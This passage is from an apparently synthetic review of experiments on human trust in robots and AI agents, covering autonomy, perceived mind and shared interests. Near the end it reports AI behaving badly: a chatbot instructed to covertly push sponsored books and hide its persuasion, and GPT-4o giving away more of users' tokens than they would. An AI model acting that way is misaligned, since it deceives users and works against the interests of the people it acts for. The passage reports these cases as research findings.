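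This result is encouraging for people who build robots that work with humans, but it is an odd test of autonomy because the more autonomous robot could not move until the human agreed. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, its user went from operator to collaborator, which gives the robot much less autonomy than a machine that works while its user sleeps. The players may also have liked the robot because they scored more points with it, or because it explained itself. They might have felt the same about a robot that obeyed every order but gave equally good advice.

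Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested a wider range of autonomy by having people search for enemy targets with four drones, in order to choose the safest route for a convoy. At the lowest level of autonomy, the drones only helped to detect targets. At the second, they also suggested whether a target was friend or enemy, and at the third, they classified it themselves but needed a person to confirm. At the highest level, they classified and confirmed targets themselves unless the person vetoed the decision. An editorial, *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, reports that performance, stress and workload seemed better at the two highest levels, but that trust did not differ significantly between any of the four.

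People may also care about a machine's place in the hierarchy. In Gall and Stanton's experiment, 31 people guided aircraft with advice from AI teammates whose uniforms showed one, two or three stars. Every player had two stars, and all the AIs made errors at the same rate. Players accepted advice more often from lower-ranked AIs than from higher-ranked ones. The experiment varied status rather than autonomy, and a check found no evidence that players perceived the ranks as the researchers intended. Still, the result fits the idea that people prefer a capable machine that remains their subordinate.

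### Software agents and the feeling of control

More recent experiments let people use AI agents based on large language models. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 450 Americans whose agent spoke for them in a group chat about either work or a family trip. Participants first supplied real information about themselves, including things they did not want the others in such a chat to know.

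The researchers assigned each person to one of three levels of autonomy. The least autonomous agent drafted messages and waited for approval before sending them. The intermediate agent sent most messages itself, but stopped to ask when a separate AI model detected sensitive information in a draft. The fully autonomous agent sent every message itself while its user watched, unable to intervene.

Zhang and colleagues found that people trusted a fully autonomous agent about as much as one that needed approval for every message, with no significant difference between them. An agent with intermediate autonomy scored 0.49 points higher on trust than the one that always asked. The study also varied the agent's access to personal information. An agent with no access scored 0.97 points higher on trust than one with full access, so access to personal information seems to have mattered at least as much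 as autonomy. Full access reduced trust less when the agent would stop and ask the user.

People with this middle agent felt more in control than people who approved every message, even though they made fewer of the decisions. They were also better at noticing when private information was about to leak. Perhaps someone who has to approve twenty harmless messages stops reading them and misses the one that mentions her medical appointment. If the agent interrupts her only for that message, she knows why it is asking.

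Zhang and colleagues estimate that this greater feeling of control added 0.20 points to trust, but the plausible range is 0.01 to 0.39, so the effect could be tiny. They measured control and trust in the same questionnaire after the chat, so people who trusted the agent for other reasons may have said they felt in control of it. The other members of the chat were software following mostly scripted lines, so no real colleague or relative learned anyone's secrets. Participants also didn't depend on the agent for anything important, unlike people whose cases a government lets AI decide.

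*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), a small experiment, suggests something similar. Its 27 participants rated three versions of a system that automated medication tasks in different ways. They rated their sense of control at 3.86, 4.01 and 3.14, and their trust at 3.86, 4.00 and 3.72. Trust was lowest in the version that left people feeling least in control, but it fell much less than control did. The trust score included a question about double-checking the system's output, so it partly measured whether people relied on the system sensibly.

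Fallahi and colleagues describe older robot studies that also support moderate autonomy. In one, where a person and a robot cleared a table, a medium level of autonomy was best for trust. In another, trust dropped when robots carried out essential tasks without human supervision.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people judged, how they encountered the machine and what the researchers meant by autonomy. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the main experiments found a clear negative reaction.

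| Experiment | What people judged | How they encountered it | What the more autonomous machine did | Effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Złotowski and colleagues | Robots in general | Video | Acted alone and could disregard commands | More threat, less acceptance |
| Stapels and Eyssel | One home robot | Written description | Took the initiative, but asked before playing music | No clear change in trust, more liking |
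| Fallahi and colleagues | One robot | In person | Behaved identically, but supposedly without an operator | Higher rated sincerity only |
| Azhar and Sklar | A robot partner | Played a game with it | Discussed decisions and waited for agreement | Preference for the more autonomous robot |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Four drones | Ran a simulated mission | Classified targets, subject to a human veto | No clear change in trust |
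| Zhang and colleagues | One software agent | Used it in a chat | Sent every message without approval | No clear change in trust |

People may answer differently when asked about robots in general. In *Can we control it?*, people reacted with hostility to a whole category of machines and the research behind it, while participants in the other experiments answered questions about a machine they had in front of them or in mind. This explanation is plausible, but comparing these experiments cannot confirm it because they also differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers would need to show people a single robot and ask them both whether they trust it and whether they want more robots like it. Stapels and Eyssel could not do this because they asked only about trust in VIVA, and none of the later experiments reused the 2017 video.

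A lack of experience could also make people more fearful. Someone who has only watched a video of a robot, rather than worked with it for an hour, must guess more about how it would behave, and may draw on films in which robots turn against people. But the students who read about VIVA had no experience of it either, and they did not trust the more autonomous version less. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because they hardly noticed VIVA's autonomy, but it leaves little evidence in the explanation's favour.

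People may also weigh different things when a machine threatens humanity than when it is useful to them. The VIVA students' lists give some support to this. Help with tasks came up 241 times, privacy and data security 143 times, and fear of losing their own autonomy, for example by depending on the robot, 81 times. Only 22 entries mentioned a realistic threat such as the robot becoming autonomous. The students were mostly thinking about their own homes and data, but Stapels and Eyssel had asked them about having the robot at home, which encouraged personal answers. Usefulness also better explains why people might not mind autonomy than why they would trust it, since the drone operators performed better with more autonomous drones but did not trust them significantly more.

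The explanation that best fits these results is that people object to machines that can defy them, but mind much less when machines act independently within limits. The robots in the 2017 video could disregard a command, whereas VIVA asked first, the treasure-hunting robot waited for agreement, and the drones accepted a veto. The treasure-hunting robot is an especially useful comparison because it could also disagree with its human partner, but had to win the partner over before acting.

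The fully autonomous chat agent doesn't fit this explanation well, because its users could not stop it and yet did not trust it significantly less. But they knew in advance that it would send messages without asking, so it acted as they expected, unlike an agent that ignores a user's instruction to stop.

Researchers could separate the effects of autonomy and disobedience by testing how people react to four versions of the same robot. Two would plan their own work and two would follow instructions step by step. In each pair, one would stop when told to and the other would carry on. If autonomy alone causes the hostility, people should react badly even to the robot that plans its own work and stops when told to. If disobedience is the cause, they should accept that robot and object to both that carry on.

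## Experiments on seeing a mind in the machine

A robot that ignores an order to stop may seem to have a mind of its own. That impression could affect trust regardless of what the robot does, so researchers have also studied it separately. In their experiments, people mostly trusted a machine more when they thought it could reason and plan. Thinking that it could feel made them more generous towards it, but not more willing to depend on it.

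### Thinking and feeling

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used 2,399 online surveys to test psychologists' earlier assumption that minds differ only in amount, so that a dog has more mind than a frog and a person has more than a dog. In most surveys, people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on a single mental capacity. For example, they judged whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee is better able to feel pain. The characters also included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

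The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found two groups. Experience covered 11 of the 18 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. A character could have a lot of one and little of the other. People thought God, for example, had a great deal of agency but little experience.

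The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. The more agency a character had, the more people thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). The more experience it had, the more painful people said they would find harming it (0.85). This is a reason to expect the dimensions to affect trust differently, because people deciding whether to trust a stranger care mainly about what he will do, and care more about how he feels when deciding whether to help him.

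Researchers disagree about whether there are only two dimensions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, note that others find three, which they call body, heart and mind. Also, only one of the 13 characters in the original study was a machine, so its dimensions mostly describe how people think about living things.

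### Investing in a bot and giving it money

Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, tested whether each dimension affects a different kind of behaviour. They used a trust game like the one in Oksanen and colleagues' experiment, but with real money, and a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. The partner makes no decision in the dictator game, so the player can't expect anything back, and researchers treat the gift as a measure of generosity.

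In the main study, 730 Americans played both games with six robots, each represented by a picture. The pictures ranged from an obviously mechanical face to an apparently human one, with an eerie, almost human face in between. The researchers told players that the robots could make decisions and had been programmed to interact socially with people. Players earned a bonus based on their results. Afterwards, they rated how much agency and experience each robot seemed to have.

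In the dictator game, players gave more to robots that seemed to have more experience, and perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in gifts. In the trust game, they sent more to robots that seemed to have more agency, and perceived agency accounted for 65% of the variation in money sent. Both percentages appear to describe differences between six averages, one for each picture, rather than between 730 people, so they are less impressive than they seem. Robots that seemed to have more agency also had more pleasant faces (a correlation of 0.90), so players may have sent them more money because they liked how they looked.

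Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 150 new participants, keeping the picture the same and changing the text. They described the robot as either capable or incapable of feeling pain, and as either capable or incapable of "planning actions and exercising self-control", which made four versions. Players gave more to robots described as able to feel pain, whether or not they could plan. In the trust game, players sent more to robots described as able to plan and control themselves, whether or not they could feel pain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different picture, the results did not differ significantly.

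The sentences caused this result, because nothing else changed. How the players interpreted them is less clear. A robot that can't plan or control itself sounds broken, and few people would invest money with a broken machine. "Self-control" may also suggest that the robot will resist the temptation to keep everything, which describes its honesty as much as its mind. A sentence that mentioned only planning might have made some players suspicious of the robot's plans.

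### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for information than to invest money with it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, about as often as the participants.

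Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43% of participants chose the lowest score, while the rest allowed at least some possibility of it.

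When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often. In the researchers' model, a 10-point higher intelligence rating went with roughly 3 percentage points more switching, at least among people who saw hardly any capacity for experience in ChatGPT. People who saw more of that capacity switched somewhat less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, a drawback in a source of facts.

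How conscious people thought ChatGPT was had no clear relationship with whether they took its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship but could not distinguish a weak negative one from none. However, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Asking only about trust would therefore have suggested that people trust a conscious-seeming AI more, even though the count of switches showed no greater reliance on it.

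All of these results are correlational, because the researchers measured people's existing beliefs about ChatGPT and did not try to change them. Seeing ChatGPT as intelligent may make people take its advice, but liking ChatGPT may also lead people both to rate it as intelligent and to follow its advice. Taking the advice did not help participants, who got 62.7% of their answers right before seeing it and 63.1% after. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were therefore relying more on advice that was no better than their own answers.

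Trust can also change without any change in perceived mind. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Only the companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities. But the machine and tool videos still affected how people felt about the models, including how much they trusted the models' output.

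### Machines that make moral decisions

Deciding whether to release a prisoner might require a conscience, unlike estimating a country's population. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked people to rate on a five-point scale how permissible it was for a person or a machine to make life-changing decisions. Participants rated life-and-death decisions on the road 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for an autonomous program. They rated parole decisions 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer called CompNet. These ratings measure acceptance rather than trust, since nobody had to depend on the decision.

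People might object only because they expect a machine to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray also told participants how the decision turned out. In one story, an operation could save a child from permanent paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Even when the operation succeeded, participants found it less permissible for HealthComp to have made the decision (2.71) than for Dr Jones (3.43).

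Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because they think machines lack a full mind. Participants in the parole study rated CompNet somewhat lower than the committee on agency (2.73 against 3.88) and far lower on experience (1.20 against 3.70). The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in permissibility would remain if a machine and a person seemed to have equally complete minds. By a rough calculation from their figures, perceived mind accounted for about 60% of the gap, mostly through agency.

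It is less clear which part of the mind people think machines lack. In one study's story of a failed drone strike that killed four children, experience accounted for more of the gap than agency did. In its story of a successful operation, only agency made a significant contribution. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) finds that people judge machines more like humans when the machines seem to have more agency, but not when they seem to have more experience.

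Bigman and Gray randomly assigned who made the decision, so the difference they found between people and machines is causal. But they only measured how much mind people saw, so the evidence that mind explains this difference is correlational. A doctor differs from a computer in many other ways, such as being able to lose her licence or explain herself to the parents. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, a 2025 study, one participant objected that anyone who can't answer for their actions should not make moral decisions. That objection would apply even if the machine had feelings. By contrast, some of the experts interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’*, also from 2025, thought self-driving cars should not decide whom to kill because they lack "gut feeling, emotion or empathy".

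Bigman and Gray tried once to change perceived experience directly. They played 240 people a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version did not make people significantly more accepting (2.43 against 2.29). This is only weak evidence against the idea that machines need only seem to feel to be accepted, because the recording didn't persuade many people. The expressive version raised HealthComp's experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, little more than a quarter of the way to the 3.96 that participants in an earlier study had given Dr Jones.

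Other changes had larger effects. When 100 people were asked to choose who should decide about the operation, 64 chose Dr Jones advised by HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and only 4 chose HealthComp alone. In another study, participants learned the success rates of Dr Jones and HealthComp before choosing between them. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose HealthComp, but when HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time, 72% did. People who rated only one decision-maker were no more accepting of HealthComp at 95% than at 75%, even though they knew that the average doctor achieved 75%. A better record seems to have helped mainly when people had to compare it directly with a worse one.

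People may also be glad to let a machine make an unpleasant moral decision for them, even if they think machines shouldn't make moral decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a doctoral thesis by Hüholt (2026), reports two experiments in which 5,639 people could either make a real decision about a charitable donation themselves or delegate it. They delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Delegating made them feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to the AI.

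### The same AI on different tasks

Another part of the thesis, written with three colleagues, tested whether people see more mind in a chatbot when it does a more human-like task. The researchers distinguished human-like tasks, in which the AI stands in for a person one might otherwise talk to, from computer-like tasks, in which it is used as a technical tool. They report 624 participants across three experiments, but only the third, with 179 students, measured trust.

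The earlier experiments looked at what people wanted from a chatbot. In one, 63% of those choosing a mental health adviser preferred a version that called itself "I", expressed concern and used emoticons, compared with 30% of those choosing a controller for lights and heating. In another, 153 people wanted a helper to have more capacity for feeling when the task was human-like, but wanted the same amount of agency whether or not the task was human-like.

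In the experiment on trust, every student used ChatGPT for four tasks, in random order. Two were computer-like (coding and looking up information) and two were human-like (discussing a mental health problem and a moral question). The students had to send at least six messages per task. During the human-like tasks, they saw more agency and experience in ChatGPT but trusted it less.

The more students' perception of a mind in ChatGPT increased, the less their trust in it tended to fall. In Hüholt's model, trust fell by 0.16 overall, and would have fallen by an estimated 0.22 if the human-like tasks had not also made ChatGPT seem to have more of a mind. Perceived agency was associated with more trust in both ChatGPT's competence and its goodwill, whereas perceived experience was associated only with more trust in its goodwill.

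The effect of the tasks is causal, because every student did all four in random order, but the link between perceived mind and trust is again correlational. The experiment also doesn't show why the human-like tasks lowered trust. Students may have trusted ChatGPT less on these tasks because they can run code to see whether it works but can't check moral advice that way. They may also have thought ChatGPT was worse at those tasks. The version they used, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, so current models might produce a smaller difference or none.

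### Cars with good intentions

Researchers on risk have often assumed that people judge a car's competence but reserve judgments of integrity for its makers, since a car cannot intend to deceive anyone. Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, challenged this assumption in four studies with 3,937 participants in total.

In one survey, 1,691 people rated a self-driving car's integrity by saying how far they would trust it "to do the right thing" and "to have good intentions". They also rated the car's competence, and its manufacturer's competence and integrity. People who saw more integrity in the car were more willing to ride in one, even after the researchers allowed for the other three ratings. Ratings of the manufacturer's integrity did not predict willingness to ride. In a similar survey of 853 people about airplanes,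 ratings of the plane's integrity did not predict willingness to fly.

Hurst and Sintov suggest that people judge a self-driving car as a moral agent because no human is in charge of it, whereas an airplane has a pilot. The comparison offers some support for this, but airplanes are also far more familiar, and people who have flown many times may no longer think about anyone's intentions. The surveys are correlational, and someone who already wants a self-driving car may agree with any favorable statement about it, including that it has good intentions.

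A further experiment provides causal evidence. In it, 939 people each read one of eight randomly assigned messages about a self-driving car or its manufacturer. Each message described the car or company as having high or low integrity and high or low competence. In the high-integrity messages, the car or company cared about passengers' safety, was open and had the public interest in mind. In the low-integrity messages, it lacked these qualities. Support for policies favouring self-driving cars averaged 4.02 out of 6 after the high-integrity messages and 3.77 after the low-integrity ones. Willingness to use such cars averaged 4.76 and 4.34 out of 7, respectively. These differences are small, accounting for 1% to 2% of the variation between people.

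The experiment had no group that read a neutral message, so it is unclear whether the praise raised support or the criticism lowered it. A car that "does not care about passenger safety" might put people off for reasons that have little to do with moral agency. The effect was about as large when the message described the manufacturer as when it described the car. This fits poorly with Vanneste and Puranam's prediction that people will care less about the designer as machines seem more agentic, though Hurst and Sintov did not measure how much agency people saw in the car.

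Perceived integrity is different from perceived mind. People probably have to believe a car has some ability to choose before they can think it means well, but they could believe this and still think it means harm. We therefore learn more from the messages about which intentions people want a machine to have than about whether they want it to have any.

### Too little mind and too much

People can lose trust in a machine because it seems to have too little mind, and perhaps also because it seems to have too much, since the two reactions can concern different mental capacities. The evidence is stronger that too little agency reduces trust. Players in Oudah and colleagues' experiment sent less money to a robot that couldn't plan or control itself, whether or not it could feel pain. Bigman and Gray's participants also thought that machines had too little mind to make moral decisions, but this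 affected their acceptance of machines making those decisions, which is not the same as trust, and accountability may have mattered as much as mind.

Most of the evidence about seeing too much mind in a machine concerns feelings. *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) suggests that human-looking robots are unsettling because they appear to have human minds. According to Oudah and colleagues, the study found that people see experience in eerie robots and feel uneasy because they think machines fundamentally lack it. This would fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took slightly less advice from a chatbot they credited with feelings. It would also fit the failure of HealthComp's expressive voice to win people over, if unease about the voice cancelled out any benefit of seeming to care.

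Oudah and colleagues' pictures complicate this explanation. The most human-looking robot seemed to have the most experience, but people found it pleasant. The eerie robot seemed to have much more experience than the slightly more mechanical one before it, but slightly less agency. People may therefore dislike machines that seem more able to feel than to think, rather than all machines that seem to feel. Gray and Wegner compared only two robots, too few to distinguish between these possibilities. Unease also doesn't always mean distrust, since a patient might find a robot nurse's face unsettling but still take the pills it hands her.

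None of these experiments found that greater perceived agency lowered trust by itself, but they gave participants little reason to fear that agency. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* mentions an older model of stereotypes, in which people tend to fear those who seem competent but cold, and gives killer robots as an example. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT was trying to mislead them about Colombia's population. If they had, those who thought it was highly intelligent might have been the least willing to take its advice.

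## Experiments on whether the machine shares the user's interests

In the experiments described so far, people had little reason to think that a machine's goals conflicted with their own. Other researchers have deliberately created such conflicts and found that people judge a machine more harshly when they learn that it serves another party. Without that information, people tend to assume that an AI would choose roughly as they would, and most fail to notice when it steers them toward a different choice.

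### Warmth and competence

Psychologists who study first impressions have found that people mainly want to know whether a stranger means well and whether he can act on his intentions. They call the first quality warmth, which includes friendliness and trustworthiness, and the second competence. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies, with 3,300 participants, that tested whether people judge AI systems in the same way. The AI company DeepMind funded the work and employed McKee.

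McKee and colleagues had 154 people rate real systems such as virtual assistants, chess programs and video recommenders. The more a system's interests seemed to match people's, the warmer they rated it, and the more independent it seemed, the more competent they rated it. These are only correlations, so McKee and colleagues also wrote descriptions of fictional systems and varied one detail at a time.

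In an experiment with 901 people, some read about systems with helpful goals, such as a game-playing system that found it rewarding to help a partner win. Others read about systems with other goals, such as beating opponents. Helpful goals raised ratings of shared interests only from 3.15 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, which raised warmth ratings by an estimated 0.09 points. Readers placed even the systems with other goals slightly on the aligned side of the scale. In a similar experiment with 903 people, readers rated systems that could act without prompting as more autonomous than systems that waited for a human (3.42 against 2.80), which raised competence ratings by an estimated 0.23 points.

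The last study used real money and real AI systems. Each of 1,040 people played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate but each can gain by not cooperating. Both players started a round with 10 tokens, each worth a cent, and could transfer any number to the other. Every transferred token became five:

earnings = 10 − tokens given + 5 × tokens received

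If both players gave everything, each earned 50 tokens, and if neither gave anything, each kept 10. The researchers had trained three versions of the AI partner, with rewards that made it share few, some or many tokens. These partners therefore actually had different goals, whereas the systems in the descriptions were fictional. Participants read about their partner's goals and then saw how it played.

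At the start of the game, people gave an average warmth rating of 2.26 to the least generous version of the partner, 2.80 to the middle one and 3.08 to the most generous. The partner's goals accounted for about 9% of the variation in warmth ratings at that point and 31% after two rounds, so people learned a good deal from its behaviour.

McKee and colleagues also varied autonomy in a very limited way. Some partners made their choice as soon as the round began, while others waited until the player clicked a button. Greater autonomy raised the competence rating from 3.36 to 3.68, even though waiting for a click is unrelated to how well a partner plays. This fits the competence account. The effect was somewhat smaller after the game, which also fits, though players had only two rounds of experience.

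Players who rated their partner as warmer gave it more in the first round. The effect was modest. By a rough calculation, one extra point of warmth would raise a gift of 5 tokens to about 5.4. Competence ratings did not predict first-round gifts. In the second round, higher ratings of both warmth and competence went with larger gifts, but players made those ratings after the game. Players who had just been generous may have rated their partner more kindly to match what they gave.

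These gifts are also a doubtful measure of trust. Unlike in a trust game, the partner could not respond to a gift within the same round, so the giver could not profit from a gift in the last round. The gifts show that people are more willing to cooperate with a machine that seems to mean well, but people may have been returning a favour rather than showing trust.

### AI that serves the company instead of the customer

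An AI system may also serve its developer at the user's expense. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this makes people more likely to believe conspiracy theories about AI, such as that governments use it to control people or that AI itself is plotting to do so. In a survey of 300 Americans, these beliefs were stronger among people who saw AI as autonomous (a correlation of 0.32) and weaker among those who thought it shared human interests (−0.19). The beliefs were not significantly related to how intelligent or transparent AI seemed.

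Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments with fictional products. ShopWise recommended goods in a shopping app, and ChatBanker answered questions in a banking app. The experiments varied whether each product needed information or instructions from users and whether it served the users' interests or the company's. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements, including one that governments or corporations use ShopWise to "collect personal information in order to control society".

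The table gives average agreement, with the share of the variation that each difference accounted for in brackets.

| Product and participants | Needs users' input → works without it | Serves users → serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.83 → 3.74 (8.6%) | 2.97 → 3.61 (3.4%) |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.59 → 3.13 (3.2%) | 2.60 → 3.10 (2.7%) |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 → 3.43 (5.2%) | 2.70 → 3.45 (6.0%) |

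Autonomy and conflicting interests both increased suspicion in every experiment. All the averages stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still rejected the conspiracy theories, though less firmly.

None of the three experiments found that autonomy generally had a larger effect when the machine served somebody else's interests over the user's, although the pattern in the last experiment differed between the two countries. Autonomy would be expected to worry people most in that situation if competence is less welcome when interests conflict. Instead, people seem to have treated autonomy and conflicting interests as two separate reasons for suspicion.

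The conflict also mattered more among Chinese participants than among Americans. Serving the company accounted for 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs among the Chinese participants but only about 1% among the Americans. Part of the reason may be that the Chinese participants were more willing to believe the descriptions they read, such as the statement that ShopWise served its users.

The effect of autonomy is harder to interpret because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, their descriptions linked autonomy to privacy. If a banking assistant gives personal advice without asking any questions, a reader might reasonably conclude that it has been watching her account. The researchers also did not measure trust or acceptance.

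### Predicting what an AI would choose

The researchers in these experiments told participants whose interests the machine served, but users normally have to guess. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people guess, using a panel of 300 Americans in January 2025.

Participants first made nine economic choices of their own, such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger, how much to gamble and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when acting for a human user in the same situations. They could read the researchers' instructions to the chatbot, and they earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

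| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens gambled, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

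In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this with a score:

score = 1 − (distance from prediction to AI's choice) ÷ (distance from prediction to AI's choice + distance from prediction to people's choice)

A score of 1 means that people predicted the AI's choices perfectly, and 0 means that they expected it to choose as people do. For giving to a stranger, the prediction was 17.3 tokens away from the AI's choice and 4.4 away from people's, so the score is 1 − 17.3/(17.3 + 4.4), or 0.20. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

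The score overstates how well people did on the gambling problem in the table. They expected the AI to gamble slightly more than they did, but it gambled far less. Because the formula ignores direction, they still scored 0.15 for a guess that was further from the AI's actual choice than their own choice was.

A user who would give a stranger about a quarter of her tokens would, on average, have given away almost half if she had asked GPT-4o to decide for her. Some people may admire this generosity, but GPT-4o was giving away the user's tokens. Its preferences were misaligned with hers in that sense, although it showed no sign of hostility towards its users and nobody intended it to act against anyone.

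People also expected the AI to share their individual tastes. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more. Across the nine problems, this figure ranged from 1.5 to 4.9. The participants can't all have been right, because they were predicting the same chatbot. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

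People who used AI on at least two days a week projected their tastes onto it about as much as others did, and their predictions were no more accurate, so experience did not clearly help. He and colleagues also asked a separate group of 300 people to predict other humans' choices. That group projected about as much, but its average predictions were much closer to the truth, since assuming that others resemble oneself works fairly well with people and less well with a chatbot.

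The size of the error depends on the model. He and colleagues also compared the predictions with the choices of three other models of the time, and in a few cases the predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's. Newer models may choose more like people expect. People are likely to keep projecting their individual tastes onto AI for longer, because no single answer can match the tastes of both a generous user and a stingy one.

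### How a better AI can leave its user worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how these errors could lead people to delegate decisions that they should make themselves. In the model, the right action depends on details that the user doesn't know. She can act without knowing them, make an effort to find out, or let an AI decide. The AI has the details, but its action differs from the right one by some amount, called its bias, which the user underestimates.

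Suppose a user has to decide how much to give to a charity. The right amount varies from charity to charity, with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. She loses points equal to the square of her error in dollars, so she loses 100 points if she gives $10 too much. If she always gives $50, she loses 100 points on average. If she reads the charity's accounts, she finds the right amount but loses 90 points for the effort. If the AI reads the accounts for her, she loses no points for effort, but the AI always gives *b* dollars too much, so she loses *b*² points.

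She notices only a fraction, *r*, of the AI's bias, *b*, so she expects to lose (*r* × *b*)² points by delegating. She delegates if this is less than 90, the loss from her best alternative. The table assumes that she notices half of the bias (*r* = 0.5), though participants in the experiment noticed much less.

| AI's bias | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Loss she suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
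| $24 | 144 | Reads the accounts | 90 |
| $16 | 64 | Delegates | 256 |
| $8 | 16 | Delegates | 64 |

When the bias is $24, even a user who sees only half of it can tell that the AI is unsuitable. If the developer reduces the bias to $16, the AI does the task better, but the user now relies on it when she shouldn't, and her loss almost triples. She benefits only once the bias has fallen much further. A user who knew the true bias would keep reading the accounts until delegation was worthwhile, so no improvement could harm her.

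Projecting one's own tastes onto the AI can have an equally odd result. Suppose that the AI always gives what would be right for the average person. One user would ideally give $15 more than that and another $20 more, and both believe that the AI shares 40% of their extra generosity. The first expects it to give $9 too little, which would lose her 81 points, so she delegates. It actually gives $15 too little, and she loses 225. The second expects it to give $12 too little, which would lose him 144 points, so he reads the accounts and loses only 90. He does better because his tastes are unusual enough for him to realise that the AI doesn't share them.

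The experiment did not test whether people would delegate too much, since nobody in it could hand over a decision. The model also leaves out betrayal aversion, which might make people reluctant to delegate even when they expect a good result. It covers only a single decision, whereas a user who saw her bank statement every month might eventually notice that the AI was giving away too much.

### Whether people notice a conflict by themselves

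Experience with an AI should help users most when its recommendations reveal whose interests it serves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this by asking 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top or one of several versions of a chatbot.

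With the search page, 22% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61%. Only 22% of the people who used that version later reported noticing any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. With another version, which had instructions to hide its persuasion, 41% chose a sponsored book and only 15% reported noticing any bias.

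The participants may have failed to notice because they had little to lose. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and a reader who ended up with one may have been happy with it. People who used any of the chatbots were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page.

People do little better when the AI's advice is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much people still relied on the adviser.

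When participants did not learn the right answers as they went, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. However, the questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing), so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. Participants also couldn't tell whether an adviser was deceiving them or making honest mistakes, so the experiment measures how much people rely on bad advice but not how they judge the adviser's motives.

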